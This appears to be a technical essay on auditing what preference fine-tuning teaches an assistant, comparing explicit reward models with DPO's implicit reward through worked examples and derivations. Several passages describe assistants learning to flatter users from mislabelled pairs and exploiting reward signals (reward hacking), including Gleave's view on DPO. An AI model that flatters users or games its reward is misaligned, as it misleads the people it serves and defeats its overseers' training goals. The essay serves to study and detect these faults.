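# Auditing what an assistant has learned to prefer: explicit reward models compared with direct preference losses

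## Reward models, direct preference losses and what an audit looks for

Preference fine-tuning is the stage of training that adjusts a language model to give the kinds of answer people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns the question-and-answer format from worked examples. The training data consist of comparisons, in which a person reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Many thousands of these judgements shape the assistant's tone, candour and helpfulness.

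Developers have two main ways of turning those marks into a changed model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate network, the reward model, to score replies, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. With a direct preference loss, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, they skip the reward model and adjust the assistant's probabilities on the pairs themselves. The choice matters to anyone who wants to audit the result: to find out what the assistant has come to favour, and whether anybody intended it. RLHF leaves behind a second network that an auditor can test. DPO leaves only the assistant and the model it started from. (A "preference" of an assistant here means a tendency to give one kind of reply a higher probability than another. It implies nothing about wants or feelings.)

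### One pair through both methods

Suppose a user asks an assistant to write in a summary that prices are back where they began because they rose 20% and then fell 20%. One reply praises the user's clear thinking and writes the sentence. The other explains that prices ended 4% lower, since a price of 100 would rise to 120 and then fall to 96. A hurried labeller marks the flattering reply as better. The prompt, the two replies and the labeller's choice make up a preference pair. One such mistake does little harm, but an assistant trained on many of them can learn to flatter users. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

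Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred reply (here the flattering one) and y⁻ for the rejected reply. Both methods need a rule that connects scores with choices, and both normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward, a single number for reply y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the flattering reply scores 2.0 and the correcting one 0.5, the reward margin is 1.5 and the model predicts that people will pick the flattering reply 82% of the time. The prediction depends only on the margin, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and an auditor can learn nothing from a score of 2.0 on its own.

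The formula assumes that one number per reply can represent what people want. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained many openly released models with these methods, lists problems with that assumption in RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*: preferences change while people are labelling, depend on how a question is framed, can be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A), and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. DPO has the same problems because it uses the same formula.

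Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual RLHF procedure before proposing their own. Developers take the model from supervised fine-tuning, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train this network on the pairs by minimising

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

averaged over all the pairs. The loss L is small when the network scores the preferred reply well above the rejected one. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5 it comes to 0.20, and with the same scores the wrong way round to 1.70, so training pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the labeller's mark. The result is the explicit reward model.

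Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant. The aim is to find the assistant π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The assistant π is a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with reply y. The reference model π_ref is the fixed model from which preference training starts. The dot stands for all possible replies. E denotes an average over training prompts and over replies that the assistant itself generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant has moved from the reference model by averaging log(π/π_ref) over the assistant's own replies. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, so a larger β keeps the assistant closer to the reference model, even when moving further would increase reward.

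The assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts β times the log-ratio for that reply. If β is 0.1 and the assistant now gives the flattering reply a log-probability 3 higher than the reference model did, the reward for that reply is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the assistant near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from converging on a few high-scoring answers. At this stage, the labeller's mark affects the assistant only through the reward model's scores.

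DPO uses the mark directly. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and from it Rafailov and colleagues obtained a loss that involves only the assistant and the reference model:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

again averaged over the pairs. The formula has the shape of the reward-model loss above, with β log(π/π_ref) in the place of r. That quantity is the implicit reward. It is positive for a reply that training has made more probable and negative for one that training has made less probable.

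An auditor needs the reference model to see how DPO training has changed an assistant's preferences. Suppose the reference model gives a flattering reply a log-probability of −40 and a correcting reply −36, which makes the correction about 55 times as likely. After some DPO training, the figures are −37 and −36.5. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.3 for flattery and −0.05 for the correction, a margin of 0.35 in favour of flattery. Yet the correction is still 1.6 times as likely as the flattery. An auditor who looked only at the assistant's probabilities would conclude that it leans towards correcting people, and would miss that training has been pushing it towards flattery.

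Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. Even the weighted loss depends only on the margin between the two replies. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both replies can become less likely during training, as long as the rejected one falls further, and that the probability then goes to replies that no labeller compared. A large margin therefore doesn't prove that the assistant will produce the preferred reply more often.

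### Four things to inspect

An auditor who suspects flattery has up to four objects to examine, depending on what the developer will hand over.

| Audit target | Access needed | A check for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | The prompts, both replies and the marks | Count how often labellers chose a flattering reply over a correcting one |
| Explicit reward model | The network's weights, or at least a service that returns its scores | Score flattering and correcting replies to many prompts and compare the margins |
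| Implicit reward | The probabilities that both the assistant and the reference model give to a chosen reply | Compute β log(π/π_ref) for the same replies and compare the margins |
| Assistant's behaviour | Samples of its replies | Send prompts that contain mistakes and count the corrections |

An auditor can test a reward model using only its scores. Access to the weights also lets the auditor study the internal activity that produces those scores.

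The implicit reward is harder to obtain. The code in Lambert's chapter computes it from four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies under both the trained model and the reference model, each summed over all the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). An auditor who does not know β can still rank replies, because β only scales every margin by the same factor. Using the wrong reference model is more serious, because it mixes changes from preference training with differences that were already there. When the model that had produced a public dataset was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues built a substitute reference by fitting a model to the preferred replies. That can work for training, but an auditor who has to reconstruct a lost reference gets a less certain measurement.

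Samples of an assistant's output are the easiest thing for an auditor to obtain, and outsiders have used them to find many faults in closed assistants. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that outsiders can't examine a private reward model this way, even though its owner may reuse it to train the next assistant.

### Predicting people and describing the assistant

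Predictive accuracy and fidelity are two measures of a reward that are easy to confuse. Predictive accuracy is how often the reward ranks a pair of responses as the human labellers did. Fidelity is how well the reward, or any other audit target, describes the preferences the trained assistant has acquired.

Suppose labellers more careful than the hurried one above consistently choose corrections over flattery, and a reward model trained on their choices ranks 90 of 100 fresh pairs as they do. The developers then set β so high that the assistant hardly moves from a reference model that flatters. The reward model has excellent predictive accuracy but poor fidelity, because an audit of it would describe a frank assistant when the one people use flatters them. Now suppose a second assistant is trained with DPO on the same pairs, in which the corrections happened to be longer than the flattery,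 and it learns to favour long replies. On fresh pairs where the longer reply is not the more correct one, its implicit reward agrees with the labellers only 60 times in 100. The implicit reward predicts the labellers' choices poorly, but an auditor who finds that it favours length has still learned something true about the assistant.

According to Lambert and colleagues, developers most often test a reward model by holding back some of the preference data and checking the model's agreement with it. In the literature they surveyed, aggregate agreement between humans and reward models ranged from roughly 60 to 75%. They add that such a figure is unlikely to reveal conflicts between labellers whose judgements the dataset has merged. The figure measures only agreement with people and gives no information about any assistant, since it can be computed without training one.

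The implicit reward is computed from the assistant's own probabilities, so it records exactly how the probability of a given reply has changed from the reference model. But the auditor has to choose which replies to score, and will miss a tendency that shows up only in replies nobody thought of. The implicit reward also leaves out whatever the reference model already favoured. In the worked case above, the habit of correcting came from the reference model, and the implicit reward was lower for replies that corrected.

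### How developers train assistants now

Few current assistants are trained by either method alone. Lambert's RLHF Book (print edition, July 2026) divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR uses a program instead of a model of human preferences to check the reply, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Developers combine these stages in different orders. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model finished training with a round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences.

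The open recipes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) place DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares 1,000 steps of RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter model with and without DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and the sequence that includes DPO gives the best overall results. Lambert, who worked on the project, describes using DPO for the reasoning versions too in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. He found that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning was enough by itself at that scale.

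The companies with the most capable models disclose less. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes post-training aimed at the values in its published constitution for Claude and mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". That wording suggests that preferences feed a reinforcement learning stage, which would normally mean some kind of reward model, but it does not confirm that Anthropic uses one. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI attributes the reasoning of such models to reinforcement learning, which could use verifiable rewards, reward models or both.

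Lambert still calls reward models core to RLHF in *Reward modeling*, a chapter of Manning's 2026 print edition. Direct losses are still used because they are simple and take less compute, although Lambert reads the comparisons as slightly favoring methods based on reinforcement learning.

Mixed recipes make an auditor's work harder. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings of a small training run on Ai2's OLMo 2, a model with about a billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning was followed by DPO with β at 5, then by two successive RLVR stages, each with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a reward of ten times the checking program's score. This version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the reply, so for a 200-token reply a β of 5 is equivalent to 0.025 on the undivided scale, compared with the 0.1 used above. The choice of reference is a bigger difficulty.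 If an auditor compares the final assistant with the supervised model, the ratio mixes the effects of DPO with those of the mathematics exercises. To isolate the effect of the preference pairs, the auditor needs the checkpoint saved straight after DPO, which many developers never release.

### Is a separate reward model worth having?

Lambert has made the fullest case for auditing reward models. In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in 2023, he called on OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers to let researchers query their reward models. He argued that outsiders could probe every other substantial part of the RLHF pipeline, but not the part that filters what reaches users. He returned to the subject in *Why reward models are key for alignment* in early 2024, when DPO was fast becoming the default for open models.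 His list of reward models on the public Hugging Face hub that anyone could run had only about ten entries, none from a leading laboratory.

One reason to audit a reward model is convenience. It takes a text and returns a score, so an auditor can write two statements that differ only in the viewpoint they express and compare their scores. The auditor doesn't have to find a prompt that draws the view out of a chatbot or interpret a hedged answer. Lambert and colleagues propose two such safety tests. One compares the scores of potentially harmful passages with those of neutral ones. The other searches for odd strings that receive unexpectedly high or low scores, since the assistant might come to exploit these during reinforcement learning. With DPO, the same comparison requires two language models, and the auditor has to know which reference model to use.

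Lambert also thought that reward models would show how strange the training signal can be. In the 2024 piece he fed one a sentence that grew word by word. "I love to" scored 2.17, "I love to walk" −0.39, and "I love to walk the dog" 2.31. The highest score of all, 2.38, went to a version that broke off in the middle of a question. It is a vivid demonstration, but a weak piece of evidence about assistants. Reward models normally train on complete replies, and as Lambert himself notes, developers often mark down truncated replies heavily in reinforcement learning because the scores of incomplete text vary so wildly. (He later built RewardBench at Ai2, which he describes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* as the first evaluation of reward models.)

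Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, suspected that DPO had moved reward hacking from an explicit to an implicit reward instead of eliminating it. Reward hacking occurs when an assistant earns a high reward with replies that the reward was never meant to favour. The DPO loss starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, so he expected the assistant to end up with similar incentives. He thought reward models made sense in earlier reinforcement learning, where an agent acted in a complicated environment, but that reinforcement learning had always been a slightly odd fit for language models, whose environment is little more than a prompt and a reply. He offered this view as a hunch and said he was not confident in it. Later experiments lend it some support, since the quality of directly trained assistants deteriorates in much the same pattern as under RLHF when developers let them move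 far from their reference models. However, there is no settled definition of reward hacking for training without a separate reward.

Lambert and Gleave could both be right, because two methods can create the same incentives and still produce models that differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. Lambert's case depends on the assistant faithfully learning what the reward model rewards. His 2023 piece relied on what he called a general technical consensus that reinforcement learning extracts all the information in the reward model. If that holds, a fault in the reward model predicts a fault in the assistant, and auditing the scores is an efficient way to catch it early. If the assistant learns only part of what the reward model rewards, or has habits from other stages of training, the audit can flag faults that the assistant doesn't have and miss others that it does.

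Lambert suggests that the preference pairs used to train an assistant with DPO can also train a reward model, which would give researchers a simple way to understand the data. An auditor could do this long after the assistant's release. The reward model would reflect the labellers' choices, but it would be informative about the assistant only to the extent that its rewards agree with the assistant's implicit rewards on replies outside those pairs.

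## When the KL penalty makes the two formulations equal

In an idealised case, an explicit reward model and the assistant's implicit reward give the same margin for every prompt and pair of replies. Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to derive DPO in a few lines of algebra.

### The best assistant for a given reward

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation for a moment. The assistant is then a list of probabilities π(y), one for each possible reply, and the KL-penalised objective becomes

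J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where Σ adds up over all replies. Taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a proper distribution:

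π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With π* in place, the objective shortens to

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the assistant. The KL divergence in the second is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J reaches its maximum only at π = π*. The KL penalty makes this exact solution possible. Under π*, each extra unit of reward multiplies a reply's odds against another reply by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

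### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Researchers knew this solution before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms, solving for the reward and putting the prompt back gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The reward equals the implicit reward of the best assistant plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that term exactly for a real assistant, because it depends on Z(x), a sum over every possible reply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens.

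The Bradley-Terry model doesn't need it. Both replies in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log[ π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ]

Applying the logistic function σ to the right-hand side gives the probability that a labeller prefers y⁺, with no reward term. Rafailov and colleagues then replaced the unknown π* with π, the assistant in training, and looked for the π that makes the recorded choices most probable. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of those choices.

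The DPO loss has no separate KL term; the penalty enters only through the algebra above. Computing the penalty directly would require fresh samples from the assistant as it changes, as *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out, but DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs.

### One prompt with three replies

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it ranks them in the opposite order. When β is 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. These products add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each one by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities. The table repeats the calculation with β at 0.5.

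| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference π_ref | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Optimum π* when β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| log(π*/π_ref) when β = 1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Optimum π* when β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| log(π*/π_ref) when β = 0.5 | −2.61 | −0.61 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 × log(π*/π_ref) | −1.31 | −0.31 | 0.69 |

When β is 1, the optimum scores 1.03 on the objective. An assistant that stayed at the reference model would incur no penalty and score its average reward, 0.70. One that always gave reply C would get a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. The log-ratios in the fourth row rise by exactly 1 from A to B and from B to C, just as the rewards do. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, to each log-ratio gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

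DPO recovers the same distribution from the labellers' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers pick B over A 73% of the time, C over B 73% and C over A 88%. The average DPO loss on a pair is lowest when σ of the implicit margin equals the observed share. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(2) is 0.88, the margins must be 1, 1 and 2, and only one distribution over the three replies has those margins relative to this reference model.

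With β at 0.5, the assistant moves much further, and the log-ratios rise by 2 at each step. Multiplying them by 0.5 recovers the true margins, but an auditor who assumed β was 1 would report margins twice as large and conclude that labellers prefer C to B 88% of the time, when the real figure is 73%. The assistant's probabilities would not expose the mistake, because the optimum depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β at 1 produce exactly the same assistant as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β at 0.5.

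The same log-ratio can represent different rewards in two assistants, because the reward is the log-ratio multiplied by β. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation, so a log-ratio of 3 represents a reward of 0.3 in most of their experiments and 1.5 in the summarisation ones. Notation also differs between papers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) writes the strength of the penalty as 1/β, so a large β there means a weak penalty instead of a strong one.

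Using the wrong reference model can reverse the direction of an inferred preference as well as change its size. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) considers log-linear assistants, in which a reply's log-probability is a weighted sum of its measured features, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The reward is then a weighted sum of the same features, and each weight is β times the change in the assistant's weight since supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the trained assistant has a weight of 1.5 on flattery and β is 0.1. If the reference model's weight was 1.0, the reward for flattery is 0.05. If it was 2.0, the reward is −0.05, which means training on the preference data made the assistant flatter less.

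### The conditions

Part of the result requires only that β is positive and that both models give every reply some probability. Under those conditions, an assistant is always the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. Christian and colleagues therefore treat any pair of models as a base and its fine-tuned successor, even Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, neither of which came from the other. Since an auditor can compute an implicit reward whether or not any preference training took place, obtaining one is not evidence of such training.

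More is necessary for that reward to match both the explicit reward model and the labellers' preferences:

1. The labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward r*.
2. The policy class contains π*, meaning that some setting of the assistant's weights produces it. Likewise, some setting of the reward model's weights produces r*, give or take a term that depends only on the prompt.
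3. The reference model gives every reply a probability above zero, and the comparisons link all the replies to a prompt, either directly or through other replies.
4. There are enough labels for the observed share of choices on each pair to match the true probability.
5. Training continues until the DPO loss reaches its minimum and, on the RLHF side, until the reward model and then the assistant reach their own optima.
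6. Both methods use the same reference model and the same β.

The requirement on the policy class is the least realistic. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) note in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the original derivation assumes a tabular assistant, with a separate adjustable probability for every combination of prompt and reply. No language model has anywhere near that many parameters. They prove that the assumption can be weakened to require only that some setting of the weights has r* as its implicit reward. DPO with unlimited data then finds that setting, which is also the RLHF optimum. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* for cases where the reward model can represent r* and the assistant can represent π*. But they doubt that developers usually meet this requirement, citing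 OpenAI's early instruction-following work, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter assistant.

"Enough labels" is also a more demanding condition than it sounds, because many preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the loss treats a single judgement as certain and keeps falling as the margin grows, so the fitted margin would head towards infinity if nothing restrained it. In practice, the network tends to score similar replies similarly, so a judgement on one pair can moderate the margin on another. This often gives sensible finite margins, but their size then depends on the architecture as well as the labellers' judgements.

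Coverage and sample size affect the quality of what the methods learn more than whether they agree. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optima if the reward model and the assistant can express the same rewards and the optima lie within the policy class. This holds however few pairs there are and however patchily they cover the replies, because both methods choose from the same candidate rewards using the same loss on the same pairs. With poor data, both can learn the same wrong reward, and an audit of either would then describe the assistant accurately but predict the labellers' choices badly. Two training runs can still end at different optima. If a reply appears in no comparison, the loss doesn't determine its reward, and two networks may assign it different ones.

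Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for one more condition: the RLHF optimum must give the preferred reply in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. They start from a rearrangement of the formula for π*:

log[ π*(y⁺) / π*(y⁻) ] = log[ π_ref(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁻) ] + [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] / β

If the reference model gives the rejected reply a much higher probability than the preferred one, the reward term may be too small to reverse their order. In the three-reply example, this happens when β is 4. The optimum is then roughly (0.41, 0.32, 0.27), and the assistant still gives the worst reply most often.

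The equality still holds. Multiplying the log-ratios by 4 gives −0.78, 0.22 and 1.22, and both margins are again exactly 1. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution behind the DPO loss is valid either way. Their proof that the two objectives still diverge uses only comparisons in which the higher-reward reply won. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the other reply wins 27% of the time at a margin of 1, and those comparisons stop DPO from widening the margin past 1. Without them, DPO would widen it indefinitely, even on pairs that satisfy the proposed condition. The divergence therefore comes from one-sided labels, which the requirement for enough data already excludes.

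### Rewards that differ only by prompt

The term β log Z(x) disappears from every comparison, so preference pairs can't determine it. Rafailov and colleagues make this precise by calling two rewards equivalent if their difference is a function of the prompt alone:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, since f(x) cancels in the margin. They also have the same optimal assistant, because exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both every product π_ref exp(r/β) for that prompt and their total, so it cancels when each product is divided by the total. In the three-reply example, rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) are equivalent.

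Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref), the one for which Z(x) equals 1 on every prompt. DPO can therefore represent every preference that an explicit reward model can under Bradley-Terry, and the condition on Z(x) only fixes the reward's zero point. In the example, this reward is (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97) when β is 1 and (−1.31, −0.31, 0.69) when β is 0.5.

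An auditor should not interpret the sign of an implicit reward. Reply B's is slightly negative when β is 1, even though labellers prefer B to A 73% of the time. B's probability fell from 0.30 to 0.29 only because C gained so much. The zero point of an explicit reward model is just as arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier developers shifted rewards to average zero, or subtracted the score of a human-written reply, to make reinforcement learning more stable. Neither adjustment changes the optimal policy.

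An auditor therefore cannot compare a reward model's raw scores across prompts. Suppose the model gives a flattering reply 4.0 on a prompt about a poem and 1.0 on a prompt about a medical symptom. These scores don't show that it rewards flattery more on the poem, because adding 3 to every score on the medical prompt would fit the labellers' choices equally well and produce the same assistant. The auditor has to compare each flattering reply with a second reply to the same prompt. If a correcting reply scores 3.5 on the poem and −1.0 on the symptom, the margins in favour of flattery are 0.5 and 2.0, so the model favours flattery more strongly on the medical prompt. Margins can be compared between prompts under the Bradley-Terry model because each corresponds to a definite probability of choosing the flattering reply, here 62% and 88%.

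With the usual same-prompt pairs, neither kind of reward has information about how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the theory doesn't require both replies in a comparison to answer the same prompt, and proposes asking labellers to compare across prompts. An explicit reward model trained on such comparisons could learn how the scores relate. The implicit reward could not, because a fixed rule already sets its zero point on each prompt. In the DPO derivation, the two values of Z would no longer cancel, and β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) would remain in the loss.

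### Converting one object into the other

Under the listed conditions, an auditor who has the assistant, the reference model and β can compute every margin that the explicit reward model would give. Going the other way, the explicit reward model, the reference model and β determine the relative odds of any two replies:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [ π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] × exp( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] / β )

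Suppose the reference model makes a correcting reply four times as likely as a flattering one, β is 0.5 and the reward model scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. Training would multiply the odds of flattery by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the trained assistant would be about 1.8 times as likely to flatter as to correct. The auditor can calculate this before anyone trains the assistant.

The two objects therefore carry the same information about preferences, but each is more convenient for some questions. To learn what the assistant typically says, an auditor can sample from it. A reward model only scores existing text, and the probability of any single reply still depends on the intractable Z(x). The reward model is more convenient for finding strange inputs with extreme scores. Christian and colleagues found that improbable tokens, which neither model would produce, dominate the raw log-ratios.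 The log-ratio, however, splits into a sum over tokens, which can show where in a reply the preference lies.

The equality also covers only the scores, not the computation behind them. Two networks can assign identical margins using different internal features, so analyzing a reward model may not reveal how the assistant works. Swamy and colleagues argue that for many tasks, a function that judges replies well is simpler than one that writes them well, and is therefore easier to learn from the same pairs. A simpler function might also be easier to interpret, but they measured how well each method trains an assistant, not interpretability.

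## When the equivalence fails

No real assistant meets all six conditions. A model's weights can produce only some distributions over replies, labellers often judge each pair only once, and developers stop training early or add stages that the derivation leaves out. Some of these departures change what the assistant learns, while others change only how an auditor should read the log-ratio.

### An assistant that cannot favour the best reply

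Suppose a prompt has three possible replies: A is curt, B is moderately long and C rambles. Labellers like B best, and the true rewards are 0, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each reply a probability of one third, and β is 1. The assistant has a single adjustable weight θ, which multiplies a length feature φ equal to 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C:

π(y) = exp(θφ(y)) / [ 1 + exp(θ) + exp(2θ) ]

C is the most likely response when θ is positive, and A is when θ is negative. No value of θ makes B more likely than both A and C, and B's probability is highest, at one third, when θ is 0.

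Labellers compare A with B and B with C. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they choose B 88% of the time in both comparisons. With enough labels, an unrestricted explicit reward model recovers rewards of 0 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, up to an additive constant, regardless of the mix of pairs. Reinforcement learning against this reward model then leaves θ at 0, because any other value would make B less likely and add a KL penalty.

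DPO has to fit the same choices with θ alone. The implicit margin is θ both for B over A and for C over B, so the loss is lowest when σ(θ) equals the share of comparisons that the longer reply wins. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, that share is 50% and θ is 0, as in RLHF. If 90% of the pairs are A-B pairs, the share is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or about 80%, and θ is 1.42. The assistant then gives A 4.5% of the time, B 18.7% and C 76.8%, although C loses 88% of its comparisons. The assistant's average reward falls from 0.67 to 0.37.

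The reward model's scores reflect the labellers' preferences but don't predict either assistant's behaviour. They imply that a trained assistant will give reply B 79% of the time, but the RLHF assistant gives it 33% of the time and the DPO assistant 19%. The DPO assistant's implicit reward ranks C first, which doesn't match the labellers' preferences but describes the assistant exactly. A routine accuracy test might not expose this mismatch with the labellers. On fresh pairs with the same 90:10 mix, the implicit reward agrees with them 80% of the time, and the best possible score is 88%. On an even mix, it agrees 50% of the time.

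Gopalan and colleagues prove the general result behind this example. Among the implicit rewards an assistant can express, DPO selects the one whose predicted choices are closest to the labellers' actual choices, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If the true reward is among the candidates, the weights make no difference, because that reward fits every pair perfectly. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the selected reward fits poorly.

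In one example, DPO lowers the average reward where reinforcement learning would have raised it. Three replies have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the assistant has a single weight. Increasing that weight makes the second-best reply more likely and the best reply less likely. DPO increases it when most comparisons are between the second-best reply and the worst. If all of them are, and β is 1, the best reply's probability drops from 33% to 9% and the average reward from 2 to 1.85. Reinforcement learning with the true reward would have decreased the weight. Scarce data can't explain the failure, because the proof assumes unlimited labels, an exact minimum of the loss and a reference model that gives all three replies equal probability. The analysis is less exact for larger models because it treats the implicit reward as a linear function of the weights, which is accurate only when β is large enough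 to keep the assistant near its reference.

Restricting an assistant also makes it harder to infer the reward from its behaviour. In the length example, rewards of (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0) all leave the RLHF assistant at θ = 0, so it would be the same whether labellers strongly liked or disliked B. Gopalan and colleagues group such rewards into families and show that, near the reference model, the assistant's implicit reward is the smallest member of its family, which reflects only the part of the labellers' preference that the assistant could act on.

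AuxDPO uses this result to repair DPO. It gives every reply in the training data an extra adjustable number, which the loss adds to the implicit reward. A penalty confines these numbers to patterns that would not affect reinforcement learning. In the length example, adding 2 to reply B's implicit reward fits all the labels and leaves θ at 0. After training on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons graded by AI, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of MMLU-Pro exam questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO, up from 25% before training. The gain fits the theory, but the extra numbers could also have helped by absorbing noisy labels, and the main comparison is with other direct losses, not RLHF. An auditor may find that an AuxDPO assistant's implicit reward doesn't reproduce all the labels, because the extra numbers that accounted for some of them are discarded after training.

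### Which network is too small

The length example disadvantages DPO because only the assistant is restricted. Shi and colleagues analyse cases where the reward model, the assistant or both are too limited. They assume unlimited data and judge each method by the KL-penalised objective under the true reward. The table shows their results alongside the length example with the 90:10 mix. When the reward model in the example is too small, it can give only scores of the form wφ. Fitting it to the labels gives w = 1.42, so it scores C highest.

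| Networks that can express what they need to | Result of Shi and colleagues | RLHF assistant in the example | DPO assistant in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Equal | B 79% | B 79% |
| Reward model only | RLHF at least as good | 33% each | C 77% |
| Assistant only | DPO at least as good | C 77% | B 79% |
| Neither | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win | C 77% | C 77% |

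DPO has the advantage when the reward model limits performance. A small reward model loses information about the labellers before it can reach the assistant, and DPO avoids that loss. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why DPO beat reinforcement learning in a comparison in the original DPO work, where the reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs (passes through the data).

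A weak reward model reverses the earlier situation. It misrepresents the labellers' preferences by ranking C first, but it describes the RLHF assistant's preferences perfectly because the assistant has learned the same mistake. An auditor can therefore use a reward model that predicts the labellers' choices poorly to find out what the assistant prefers.

Shi and colleagues also considered online DPO, in which labellers compare new replies that the assistant writes during training. It can beat both methods when neither network is adequate, but it can't match RLHF when only the assistant is too small, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the RLHF objective.

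They argue that the assistant is more likely to be the inadequate network, because a simple reward can require a complicated assistant. A reward model scores a finished reply, but an assistant writes one token at a time. To give the first token the right probability, it has to account for the rewards of every reply that could follow, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write each one.

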